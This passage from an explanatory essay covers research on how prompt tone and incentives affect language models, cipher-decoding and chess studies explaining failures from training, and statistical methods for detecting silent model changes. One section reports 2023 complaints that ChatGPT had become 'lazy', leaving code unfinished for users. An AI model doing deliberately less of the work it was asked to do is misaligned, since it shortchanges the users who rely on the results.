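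The July paper puts more weight on the length of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 2,195 tokens after the polite phrase and 1,222 after the neutral one. But the neutral phrase asked for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option", while the polite one asked the model to evaluate the question carefully. These instructions, rather than the tone, may explain the difference in length.

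### Money, roles and newer models

Promising recent models money for correct answers had no detectable effect either. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small sudoku puzzles. They set reasoning effort to high on models that allowed it. With each prompt, each model attempted each task 20 times, or 160 attempts in total, so an improvement of a few points in one model would have been hard to detect, but an improvement of that size across all 23 would have been much easier to detect.

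Asking a model whether a reward motivates it would give a misleading answer. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), Nahum, Sklar and colleagues promised five older models $1,000 for completing a task. The models then reported more motivation and chose that task over another more often, but incentives of this kind didn't consistently improve their work. Discouragement had a clearer effect. When the prompt called the task meaningless, answers became shorter and worse.

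Telling a model that it is an expert may help with some kinds of question and hurt with others. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), it barely raised the average rating of answers to 850 requests for advice, from 4.376 to 4.387, but lowered the average for 284 questions about concepts from 4.435 to 4.330. The paper attributes the drop to added jargon, hedging and unnecessary detail.

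An incentive can also change an agent's behaviour because of what it suggests about the situation. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents, some running on GPT-6, that had to make an estimate for an audit while messages pressed them to change it. In all twelve set-ups, the agents changed their estimates less with hints of a reward than with neutral filler of the same length. The difference was statistically significant in seven. In eleven, the hints also made the agents more likely to escalate the matter. An offer of a reward during an audit is a reason for suspicion, but the hints also praised the agents, and for GPT-6 the researchers couldn't separate the two effects.

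Few people are either polite or rude to models. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the user's tone in 250,000 conversations and found it blunt in 81.5%, polite in 5.6% and rude in 0.9%. Programmers would probably gain more from adding information to a request than from changing its tone. *RealSWE* (2026), which tested coding agents on realistic requests, found it particularly valuable to state how the software should behave and why the user wants the change.

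## Explaining failures from how a model was trained: ciphers and chess

Users found their rules about tips and politeness by trial and error. They could also have reasoned from how developers train models. Outsiders seldom know exactly which texts a company used, but they know that a language model spends most of its training learning to predict the next word of text, much of it from the internet. In 2023 researchers used this fact to predict which simple tasks GPT-4 would get wrong. A year later a blogger tried to find out why one of OpenAI's older models played chess far better than newer ones.

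### Why a probable answer should be easier

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) took their approach from cognitive science, where researchers often try to understand a mind through the problems it developed to solve. One of their examples is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later. As one would expect, it does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a related bird that depends much less on buried seeds. McCoy and colleagues likewise asked what a system would be good and bad at if it had developed to predict the next word.

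"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no more complicated, and better when the right answer is a probable piece of text. It predicted the second effect even for tasks with only one correct answer, where the answer's probability ought to be irrelevant.

The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!", and moving each letter back 13 places recovers the message. People use this version, called rot-13, to hide spoilers in online forums. The method is the same for every shift and every message, so someone who has learned it should be able to decode a strange sentence as well as an ordinary one.

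A language model might not, for a reason that follows from Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input is the same as finding the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

Here P(input | output) measures how well a decoded sentence fits the coded message, and P(output) is how common the sentence is in general. Only one sentence fits, so a perfect decoder could ignore P(output). If the model decodes imperfectly, several sentences will seem to fit somewhat, and it will be more likely to output the more common ones.

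In rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Suppose a model reads "bjy" and its decoding favours "owl" over "own" by 20 to 1. If the preceding words are "a bridge of their", "own" might be 1,000 times more common than "owl" in that position, so the overall odds favour the wrong answer, "own", by 50 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does it.

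### What GPT-4 got wrong

To test the prediction, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less probable set by having a small language model replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the least probable set, they shuffled the words of these new sentences, leaving only the first and last in place. They also checked that the coded versions of all three sets were about equally improbable, so that the difference in probability lay in the answers.

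GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. With 100 sentences in each set, the standard error of that 38-point difference is about 6 points, so chance can't explain it.

A lower score on odd sentences could have many causes, but the theory also predicts which wrong answers a model will give. In another test, the researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both gave the plausible word more often than the correct one. For example, "of their owl" became "of their own", and "otters" became "others".

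Anyone who asks a model to copy or convert text can apply this prediction by checking for errors where the right answer is unusual and close to something more common, such as a surname one letter away from a familiar one.

The prediction about rare tasks held up too. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the ordinary sentences encoded with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and below 3% on all the others. Those three shifts are the most common in C4, a large public collection of web text. A shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea, and Julius Caesar used a shift of 3. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 decoded one message about a doctor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. When the model can get little from the coded message, its answer depends mostly on P(output), which is high for famous quotations.

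One objection is that rare tasks may simply be harder. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, and people would probably find the reverse order harder too. McCoy and colleagues therefore compared this with sorting numbers. Alphabetical order comes up in C4 about 150 times as often as its reverse, but ascending and descending order come up about equally often. GPT-4 sorted 82% of the number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so going backwards wasn't a problem in itself.

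The researchers claimed only that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. Most of their experiments used simple prompts, and better ones might have raised the scores, but comparing two tasks is fair if both get the same kind of prompt.

### Whether reasoning models have the same weakness

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was a good test of the theory because its training had also rewarded it for solving problems through long private reasoning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave an early version of o1 some of the same tasks in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On rot-13, it decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. These scores were 41 and 34 points higher than GPT-4's, so the gap between probable and improbable sentences did not shrink.

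A task's rarity had mostly stopped affecting o1's scores, but it mattered again when the researchers made the tasks harder. o1 decoded a shift of 12 about as well as a shift of 13 when the sentences were probable, but did worse with 12 when they were less probable. It also had more trouble sorting a list into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order when every word began with "i".

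The length of o1's reasoning was another sign of how hard a task was for it, even when its accuracy barely changed. OpenAI hid the reasoning from users but told them how many tokens it contained. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, it was right 100% of the time. With second letters, which people rarely use, it was right 99.9% of the time but generated far more tokens.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o, which doesn't reason privately before it answers, on real words and on invented nonsense words. The table shows how many of 25 texts it converted perfectly with a simple request:

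| Task | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding real words | 25 | 20 | 17 |
| Decoding nonsense words | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Encoding real words | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoding nonsense words | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Musawi and Lu attribute GPT-4o's success to memory. Texts about Caesar's cipher are common, so the model may have learned the coded forms of many ordinary words at a shift of 3. This fits the encoding results well, since the model correctly encoded 16 real texts but only one nonsense text. Its expectations about English couldn't have helped it find the right letters, because an encoded sentence is gibberish whatever the original was.

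Memory explains decoding less well. GPT-4o also decoded far more real words than nonsense words at shifts of 6 and 9, where it can't have seen many examples. It seems more likely that the model decoded most letters correctly and corrected the rest to fit likely English text, which would fit McCoy and colleagues' account.

Another prompt required GPT-4o to write out a table of letter pairs before converting the text. Its tables were correct, but at a shift of 9 it converted only 2% of the real texts correctly, so the difficulty was evidently in applying the rule it had written down.

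*CipherBank* is less favourable to the theory. Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, gave models three examples of a cipher and asked them to work out the rule and decode a new message. They used 262 messages containing details such as names, dates and passport numbers. The table shows the percentage that three models decoded correctly with four of the nine ciphers:

| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
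|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | 83 | 73 | 60 |
| Atbash (A becomes Z, B becomes Y and so on) | 75 | 59 | 79 |
| Swapping neighbouring characters | 7 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Vigenère (a keyword sets the shift for each letter) | 2 | 0.4 | 7 |

All three models did badly on the last two ciphers, but these results are weak evidence about the effect of rarity. The keyword cipher is well known, and it is harder because the model has to find the keyword. Rot-13 and Atbash are a fairer comparison, since each swaps one letter for another by a simple rule. Rot-13 is probably much more common online, yet o1 did 19 points better on Atbash, with a standard error of about 4. So frequency doesn't reliably predict which of two ciphers a reasoning model will do better on.

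None of these tests includes the reasoning models of 2026, which may well decode short messages perfectly. Many products also let a model write and run a program, which decodes every sentence equally well. Perfect decoding wouldn't contradict the theory, because P(output) can't affect accuracy when the model makes no errors. A test of whether the effect persists would have to turn off the tools and use messages long and improbable enough to cause some errors. If the model still made none, the number of reasoning tokens might vary with P(output), as it did with o1.

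### The old model that could play chess

In September 2023, Slatton (2023) reported that OpenAI's new gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess at a rating of about 1800. GPT-4 had earlier lost badly to a very weak opponent, even when he gave it detailed prompts and descriptions of the board. The new model beat the chess program Stockfish set to a rating of 1700, lost respectably to it at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move.

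Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a player rated D points above an opponent should on average score

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A player rated 1800 should therefore score 0.64 against one rated 1700 and 0.24 against one rated 2000. A few games at each level would give only a rough rating, but they would be enough to tell this model from GPT-4.

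Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives. GPT-4 was available as a chat model, trained to reply to messages. Chess players record games in a format called PGN, as lists of moves such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, got the completion model to play by giving it the record of the game so far and letting it write the next move.

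The puzzle became widely known in November 2024, when the blogger dynomight published *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*. In it, thirteen language models played Stockfish at its lowest setting. The Llama and Qwen models, GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-3.5 all lost. But according to Dataconomy (2024), gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct won consistently, even when Stockfish played at a higher level.

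The set-up may have caused part of the gap. When one of OpenAI's models failed to produce a legal move in ten attempts, the program chose one at random, so a model that had trouble with the format could lose for that reason alone. The open models also played much worse if the prompt ended with a space, which changes how the text splits into tokens.

The post and its readers proposed many explanations, including these:

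- Large models learn chess from text, but training them for chat destroys the ability.
- OpenAI's training data contained more chess games than other companies' data.
- Other kinds of training data crowd out what a model learns about chess.
- Some versions of the standard network design suit chess better than others.
- OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess program.
- An OpenAI employee had trained the model further on chess games.
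- The models had to reply at once, with only a list of moves and no picture of the board.

After reading the replies, dynomight announced that no one had found the correct explanation, and soon published a second post.

### Getting a chat model to play

Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes the new experiments, in which dynomight tried many prompts and got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two changes that helped most were including three short examples, each a list of moves with a legal reply, and having the model repeat all the moves of the game before giving its own.

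The second post concluded that the chat format was the main cause. This fits how models are trained. In a collection of chess games, a move nearly always follows the earlier moves of the same game. In a chat, the earlier moves are in the user's message and the model starts its reply on a new line, which looks quite different from a game record. When the model repeats the game first, its next move comes straight after the earlier ones, as in the training text.

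Repeating the moves also gives the model more text to work with before it chooses a move, which might help even if the resemblance to a game record doesn't matter. To tell which explanation is right, one could have the model first write something else of the same length, such as a description of each piece's position. If the description helped as much as the record, the extra text would be the more likely cause.

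GPT-4o's improvement is strong evidence that chat training hadn't destroyed its ability to play, because a prompt can't restore an ability that no longer exists, and three short examples can't teach chess. There were earlier signs of this. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a forum post, described giving ChatGPT the full list of moves before every turn, after which it played for 30 moves at about the level of a decent club player who can't see the board. In the comments on the first post, dynomight discussed a report from an OpenAI employee, which seemed to show that training on just 100 examples brought the chat version of GPT-3.5 up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The extra training didn't take it past that level, so the result doesn't explain why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was good at chess in the first place.

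The chat format couldn't explain why other companies' models were so weak at chess, even those that dynomight tested without chat training. Willison attributes the difference to OpenAI's training data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper, discloses in an appendix that GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN format, and that OpenAI kept only games by players rated 1800 or higher. This selection for quality makes it less surprising that OpenAI's models could play.

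This minimum of 1800 may be unrelated to Slatton's estimate of about 1800 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The players in those games were on average better than the minimum, so a model that imitated them perfectly should have played better than 1800. The disclosure is also about GPT-4. OpenAI may well have used the same games for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but the appendix doesn't show that it did.

Later work made the explanation from training data more plausible. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on chess positions and their best moves, and it reached a rating of 1788 against Stockfish. So a language model can reach this level without a hidden chess program, though OpenAI's model may still have had one. An outsider could have tested for one by starting games with random moves. This would probably make a model that had learned from records of good games play worse, but it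 wouldn't weaken a chess program, which chooses its moves from the position alone.

### Language-model chess since then

Other companies' models have since learned to play chess. Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 won an exhibition tournament in August 2025 in which models received only text and had no tools. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* later reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash topped the same organisers' ratings, well ahead of the previous Gemini models. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that by April 2026 Gemini 3 Pro led one chess leaderboard's continuation mode with a rating of 1810, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led its reasoning mode with 1869.

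These ratings are close to Slatton's 2023 estimate, but that doesn't mean models have stopped improving, because each rating depends on the opponents and the rules for illegal moves, which differed. The newer results show that OpenAI's models aren't the only ones that can play, but they don't show how Google's models learned. Google may have added chess games to the training data, or its models may have become good enough at reasoning to need fewer games.

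### Predicting a failure and explaining a surprise

McCoy and colleagues made predictions that could have failed. If GPT-4 had decoded a shift of 2 as well as a shift of 1, or "owl" as reliably as "own", the results would have counted against their theory. Their prediction about improbable answers also held for o1, which didn't exist when they made it. By contrast, dynomight began with a result that everyone already knew, and the proposed explanations all fitted it because people had devised them to do so.

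The chess investigation became more convincing when dynomight found two prompt changes that made GPT-4o play almost as well as the older model. No prompt should have done that if chat training had destroyed the ability to play. But dynomight found them by trying many prompts, and picking the best of many can make a change look more effective than it is, as it did with the emotional sentences. A better test would apply the same two changes to a chat model that dynomight hadn't used in the search, and fix the number of games in advance.

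Even the successful predictions about ciphers don't establish what caused the errors. A tired person decoding by hand might also write "own" for "owl", so this kind of error doesn't require a system trained to predict words. McCoy and colleagues also left out of their analysis the later training that turns a model into an assistant, because it is much shorter, and they used C4 as a substitute for OpenAI's private data. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, by far the most common shift cipher in C4, which suggests that the substitute was imperfect. They suggest that GPT-4's data may have contained fewer forum posts and more explanations of ciphers than C4, but only OpenAI could check this.

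With o1, they couldn't tell at which stage probability affected the output. The model might make errors that favoured common text while writing its reasoning, or it might reason correctly along several lines and then choose the one with the most plausible answer. Reading the hidden reasoning, which OpenAI had access to, would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

For chess, OpenAI's records could have settled several questions quickly. Its server code would show whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct ever called a chess program, and its training data would show how many games the model had seen and whether any came from the employee's project. But OpenAI would have had to train the model again without the games to measure how much they had contributed to its play.

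## Has the model changed? Claims about GPT-4 in 2023 and how to test them

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by the summer many regular users were convinced it had got worse. OpenAI denied making it worse. Such complaints are hard to judge, because few people keep their old prompts and answers, and someone who uses a model every day will find more of its faults even if it never changes. In July, three researchers published measurements that seemed to prove the users right.

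### GPT-4 in March and June

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to two dated versions of GPT-4, from March and June, which OpenAI offered at the same time through its API. Two results got most of the attention. The June version did much worse at judging whether numbers such as 17077 were prime, and a sceptical blogger titled his reply *GPT-4 Isn't 95.2% Worse Now*. On 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, the share of answers that ran and passed the site's tests fell from 52% to 10%.

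Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, found faults in both tests. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they pointed out that all 500 numbers in the first test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks and one that always answered "composite" would get none. They tried 500 composite numbers and found the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". In the programming test, the June version added text around its code, including the marks that chat programs use to display code. LeetCode's judge received the whole answer and couldn't run it.

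Chen and colleagues then revised their paper, adding 500 composite numbers and testing the code again without the extra text:

| Test of GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code exactly as the model wrote it | 52% | 10% |
| Code with the extra text removed | 52% | 70% |

The June version apparently wrote better code, although a gain of 18 points on 50 problems could be due to chance. The June version was still 33 points worse on the number test, which is surprising if both versions were only guessing.

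The choice of composite numbers may explain this. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't get the answer from the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs evenly from 1,000 to 20,000, and about 67% of the composite numbers in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that checked the last digit and called everything else prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, or about 84% of the whole set, which matches the March version's score. The published examples also fit this explanation, though the matching score doesn't prove that the model worked this way. The March version correctly rejected 16450 and 9175, but it wrongly claimed that 4323 divided by 3 leaves a remainder.

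### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, while its behaviour is what it does with the prompt it gets. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the two change at different speeds. A model gets its abilities from a first stage of training that takes months and that developers don't repeat. Developers regularly fine-tune the finished model, which is much cheaper and can bring out or suppress abilities. They therefore expected GPT-4's behaviour to vary while its abilities stayed much the same.

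In the number test, the June version clearly stopped following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. The average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. The instruction had raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but the June version scored 51% with or without it.

Another of Chen and colleagues' tests is harder to pass by guessing. A number is "happy" if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, again and again, eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short range:

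| Prompt | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Think step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |

The March version could evidently do this task when it wrote out the steps, so Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that the models were "equally awful" is true only of primes. The June version did no worse than the March version when both answered immediately. This suggests that it could still count happy numbers but no longer tended to write out the steps. One could test this by finding a prompt that makes the June version write them out and counting its right answers again, much as dynomight found prompts that restored GPT-4o's chess performance.

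In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote that there was no evidence of lost ability and that slightly different prompts were needed to bring it out. Some abilities may still have been lost, because fine-tuning can damage them, but people who cited the paper as proof of decline had no evidence of such a loss. Zou himself told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

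A change in behaviour can still do as much harm as a lost ability. Software that ran GPT-4's code without checking its format would have broken in June, although the code itself had probably improved. But a program that used GPT-4 to look up answers in Wikipedia worked better with the June version. It matched the correct answer 37.8% of the time, up from 1.2% with the March version, which scored so low partly because it ignored the format that the program expected.

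Some of Chen and colleagues' other comparisons were more careful than the two famous ones. When they asked GPT-3.5 opinion questions, 27% of its answers differed between the March and June versions. They also ran each version twice, and the two runs differed on 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the 27% was a real change between versions. A user who remembers getting a different answer in the spring doesn't know how often the same version would have given different answers.

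### The winter break

In late 2023 users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, for example by leaving code for them to finish. Some suggested that it was imitating people, who do less work in December. ChatGPT received the current date in its system prompt, so its answers could have become shorter in December without any change to the model.

Rob Lynch, whom CIO Dive identifies as head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the idea through the API. Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a system prompt saying it was May and 477 times with one saying it was December. The average response lengths were 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a 5% difference. A t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with its standard error, gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the date made no difference, a gap this large would arise in fewer than one in four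 million such experiments.

Other people couldn't reproduce the result. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that the Harvard researcher Ian Arawjo considered the t-test invalid because answer lengths don't follow a normal distribution, and that he found no significant difference with a more suitable test. BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* gives a p-value of about 0.089 for an attempt to repeat the experiment.

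With 477 answers in each group, the averages should be close to normally distributed even if the individual lengths aren't, so a t-test is usually safe. A p-value of 0.089 also isn't evidence that the date has no effect. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation in length of about 630, so a replication would need roughly 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting his difference. The original test cost about $28, so people repeating it had a reason to use fewer answers.

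The test's design was a more serious problem. Lynch used only one task and two dates, and the Wharton experiments on politeness showed that a small change of wording can noticeably change a model's answers to a particular prompt. To show that the season was the cause, he would have needed to test many tasks with dates from all twelve months and find that the answers got shorter around December. A 5% difference in length is also a poor explanation for unfinished code.

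OpenAI took the complaints seriously but didn't accept this explanation. In December 2023, its ChatGPT account on X acknowledged the feedback that GPT-4 was getting lazier. It said that OpenAI hadn't updated the model since 11 November, that the laziness wasn't intentional and that the company was looking into a fix. In January 2024, OpenAI released a new GPT-4 Turbo preview meant to reduce laziness. Users may well have been right that GPT-4 was leaving code unfinished, but mistaken in thinking the winter break was the cause.

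### How many runs a comparison needs

Someone who suspects that a model has got worse can compare its success rate before and after. The number of runs she needs on each side is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the old success rate and p₂ is the new one. The observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would put the observed one below the line half the time. Adding another 0.84 standard errors raises the chance of detecting the change, called the power of the test, from 50% to 80%.

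For a fall from 80% to 75%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

runs on each side. A fall to 70% needs 290, and a fall to 60% needs only about 80. Someone who compares 50 runs from last month with 50 from this month has about a 9% chance of detecting the fall from 80% to 75%.

A fall of five percentage points in a model's overall success rate can matter a great deal to some users. If one request in six reaches a faulty server, as happened to some users of Claude in 2025, and the model succeeds there 50% of the time instead of 80%, the overall rate falls from 80% to 75%. Users who keep reaching the faulty server will think the model has become much worse, but a test that averages over all servers will need over a thousand runs to detect the fall.

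Comparing both versions' answers to the same questions one by one can greatly reduce this number. Suppose that on 7% of the questions the old version was right and the new one is wrong, and on 2% the old version was wrong and the new one is right. Accuracy has fallen by the same 5 points, but about 275 questions are enough to detect it, because the other 91% had the same result both times. Kübler and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, build on this idea and combine results from several benchmarks. They report that they can confidently attribute even a 0.3% fall in accuracy to real degradation using their tests.

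### Trackers that repeat the same test

Individual users rarely have a record from before a suspected change, so several projects keep one for them. *ChatLog* (2023), an early example, put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT and repeated them daily or monthly. Cost is a constant problem. DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

MarginLab runs 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro every day in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, it displays how far the success rate must move to be significant at the 5% level. The third column here is the change that it would detect 80% of the time, which is the threshold multiplied by 2.8/1.96:

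| Tasks | Significance threshold | Detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (a day) | 13.8 points | 19.7 points |
| 350 (a week) | 4.8 points | 6.9 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |

The daily figure can therefore reveal a serious breakdown, but a moderate decline takes weeks to appear. A test at the 5% level also gives a false alarm on one day in twenty, or about 18 days a year, and a worried user who checks the tracker on one of those days will think it confirms her suspicion.

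The Hacker News user qwesr123, in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, pointed out that the tracker showed a fall of about 4% over a month. This is above the four-week threshold, so the fall was probably not due to chance if MarginLab measured the earlier success rate accurately. But the tracker runs Claude Code itself, to test what customers use, so an update to that program could lower the score even if the model stayed the same.

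Other trackers make different compromises. *AI drift detection* describes AI Stupid Level's programming test, which runs every four hours with seven attempts at each of seven tasks. The 49 attempts measure those seven tasks well but could easily miss a decline on others. *Did They Nerf Claude?* asks Claude models 50 science questions twice a day through an ordinary subscription. Its operators had to remove 21 results because the account had reached its weekly limit or part of the service had failed. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have made the model seem to get worse.

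### Comparing answers without marking them

Accuracy tests record only whether an answer is right, which discards most of the information in it. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare the text of the answers instead. They wanted to check companies that sell access to models with public weights, such as Meta's Llama. Such a company might quantise the weights to save money, which means storing each number less precisely, or fine-tune the model without telling anyone. Because the original weights are public, an outsider can run them and compare the answers with the company's.

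The comparison needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two texts are. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple one that counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If P is the original model, Q is the company's service and k is the kernel, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them is

MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

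Here p and p′ are two answers from P, q and q′ are two from Q, and E is the average over all such pairs. If both sources use the same model, answers from different sources should be as similar as answers from the same source, and the MMD should be close to zero.

For example, suppose the original model writes "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the service writes "a cat sat" and "a dog sat". The original model's two outputs match in two word positions, and so do the service's. The four pairs with one output from each source match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1, or 2.

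Two small samples will differ somewhat even if they come from the same model. A permutation test estimates how much by pooling all the answers, randomly splitting them into two new groups (keeping each answer with its prompt) and recalculating the MMD, perhaps a thousand times. If 12 of 1,000 random splits give an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.012.

Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. The test's median power was 77.4% across models they had quantised or given a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a text's source. The test was much worse at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which hardly affects the output. It nearly always detected when a different model had replaced the original, but its power was only about 75% when both were versions of Llama.

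They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a particular model sold by a particular company, in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the 31 differed from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. At the 1% significance level, the test should have flagged fewer than one by chance. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and its version of Llama-3 8B was as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All the endpoints from Together AI passed, and the paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of that company.

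A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not that they are worse. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. A company might have changed a setting by mistake, or on purpose to make answers more predictable. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on resellers of official models and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave significantly different answers from OpenAI's. It also warns that passing the test covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify that a reseller is supplying the real model.

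### Detecting a change from one token

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of models like GPT-4 and Claude, so outsiders can only compare today's answers with earlier ones. They have to keep testing to learn when a change happened, and model equality testing is expensive to repeat every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues describe a much cheaper method for services that report token probabilities. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities. These vary slightly between requests, so they compare averages over many requests using a permutation test.

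Almost any change to a model's weights slightly changes these numbers, even if the change has nothing to do with the letter "x". In experiments on small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, reported probabilities.

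*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, which needs only the output tokens. The method is to find prompts where two tokens tie for the highest score, then send those prompts at a temperature of 0 or close to it. If an update raises one of the two scores by 0.05, the odds at temperature 1 change from even to 1.05 to 1, which would take thousands of requests to notice. At temperature 0.01, they change to e⁵, or about 148 to 1, so the other token almost never appears.

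To find such prompts, the researchers send short random inputs three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. Later, they send five of these prompts again, three times each. If two tokens are equally likely, a prompt's three answers will all match a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks. They found suitable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried.

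Both groups monitored real services. The first watched 189 endpoints, some of them for four months or more, and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. It found none in 19 OpenAI endpoints. The second checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes.

Suspected changes were harder to confirm than to find. When the first group asked providers about some of the early ones, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. One of the second group's eight changes matched a public announcement by Together AI that it was redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that undisclosed changes also weaken published safety evaluations, since the model a company tested may no longer be the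 one it serves.

These methods detect changes far too small for a user to notice, including changes in hardware, but they don't show whether a model has become better or worse. They could also miss a change that affects only the length of answers, because the first token might stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using them as a cheap way to decide when to run a more thorough test.

A thorough test requires answers collected before anyone suspected a change, and by the time someone does, the old version may no longer be available. In 2023 OpenAI kept its dated versions of GPT-4 available for only a few months. *You've Changed* (2025), which detects changes by comparing statistics of generated text, proposes that developers share the work by running public observatories that regularly collect models' answers. A user who suspected a change could then compare the model's new answers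 with the earlier ones.

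## Complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026, checked against the company's records

People who thought GPT-4 had got worse in 2023 never saw OpenAI's records. Anthropic has twice published an account based on its own records, after complaints about Claude in August and September 2025 and in the spring of 2026. In the 2026 case, a programmer had already analysed thousands of his own sessions, so we can compare what a careful outsider inferred with what the company says happened.

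### Three bugs in the summer of 2025

In early August 2025 some users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. Willison remarked at the time, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. By late August there were enough reports for Anthropic to investigate, and it found three separate bugs in the systems that serve the model.

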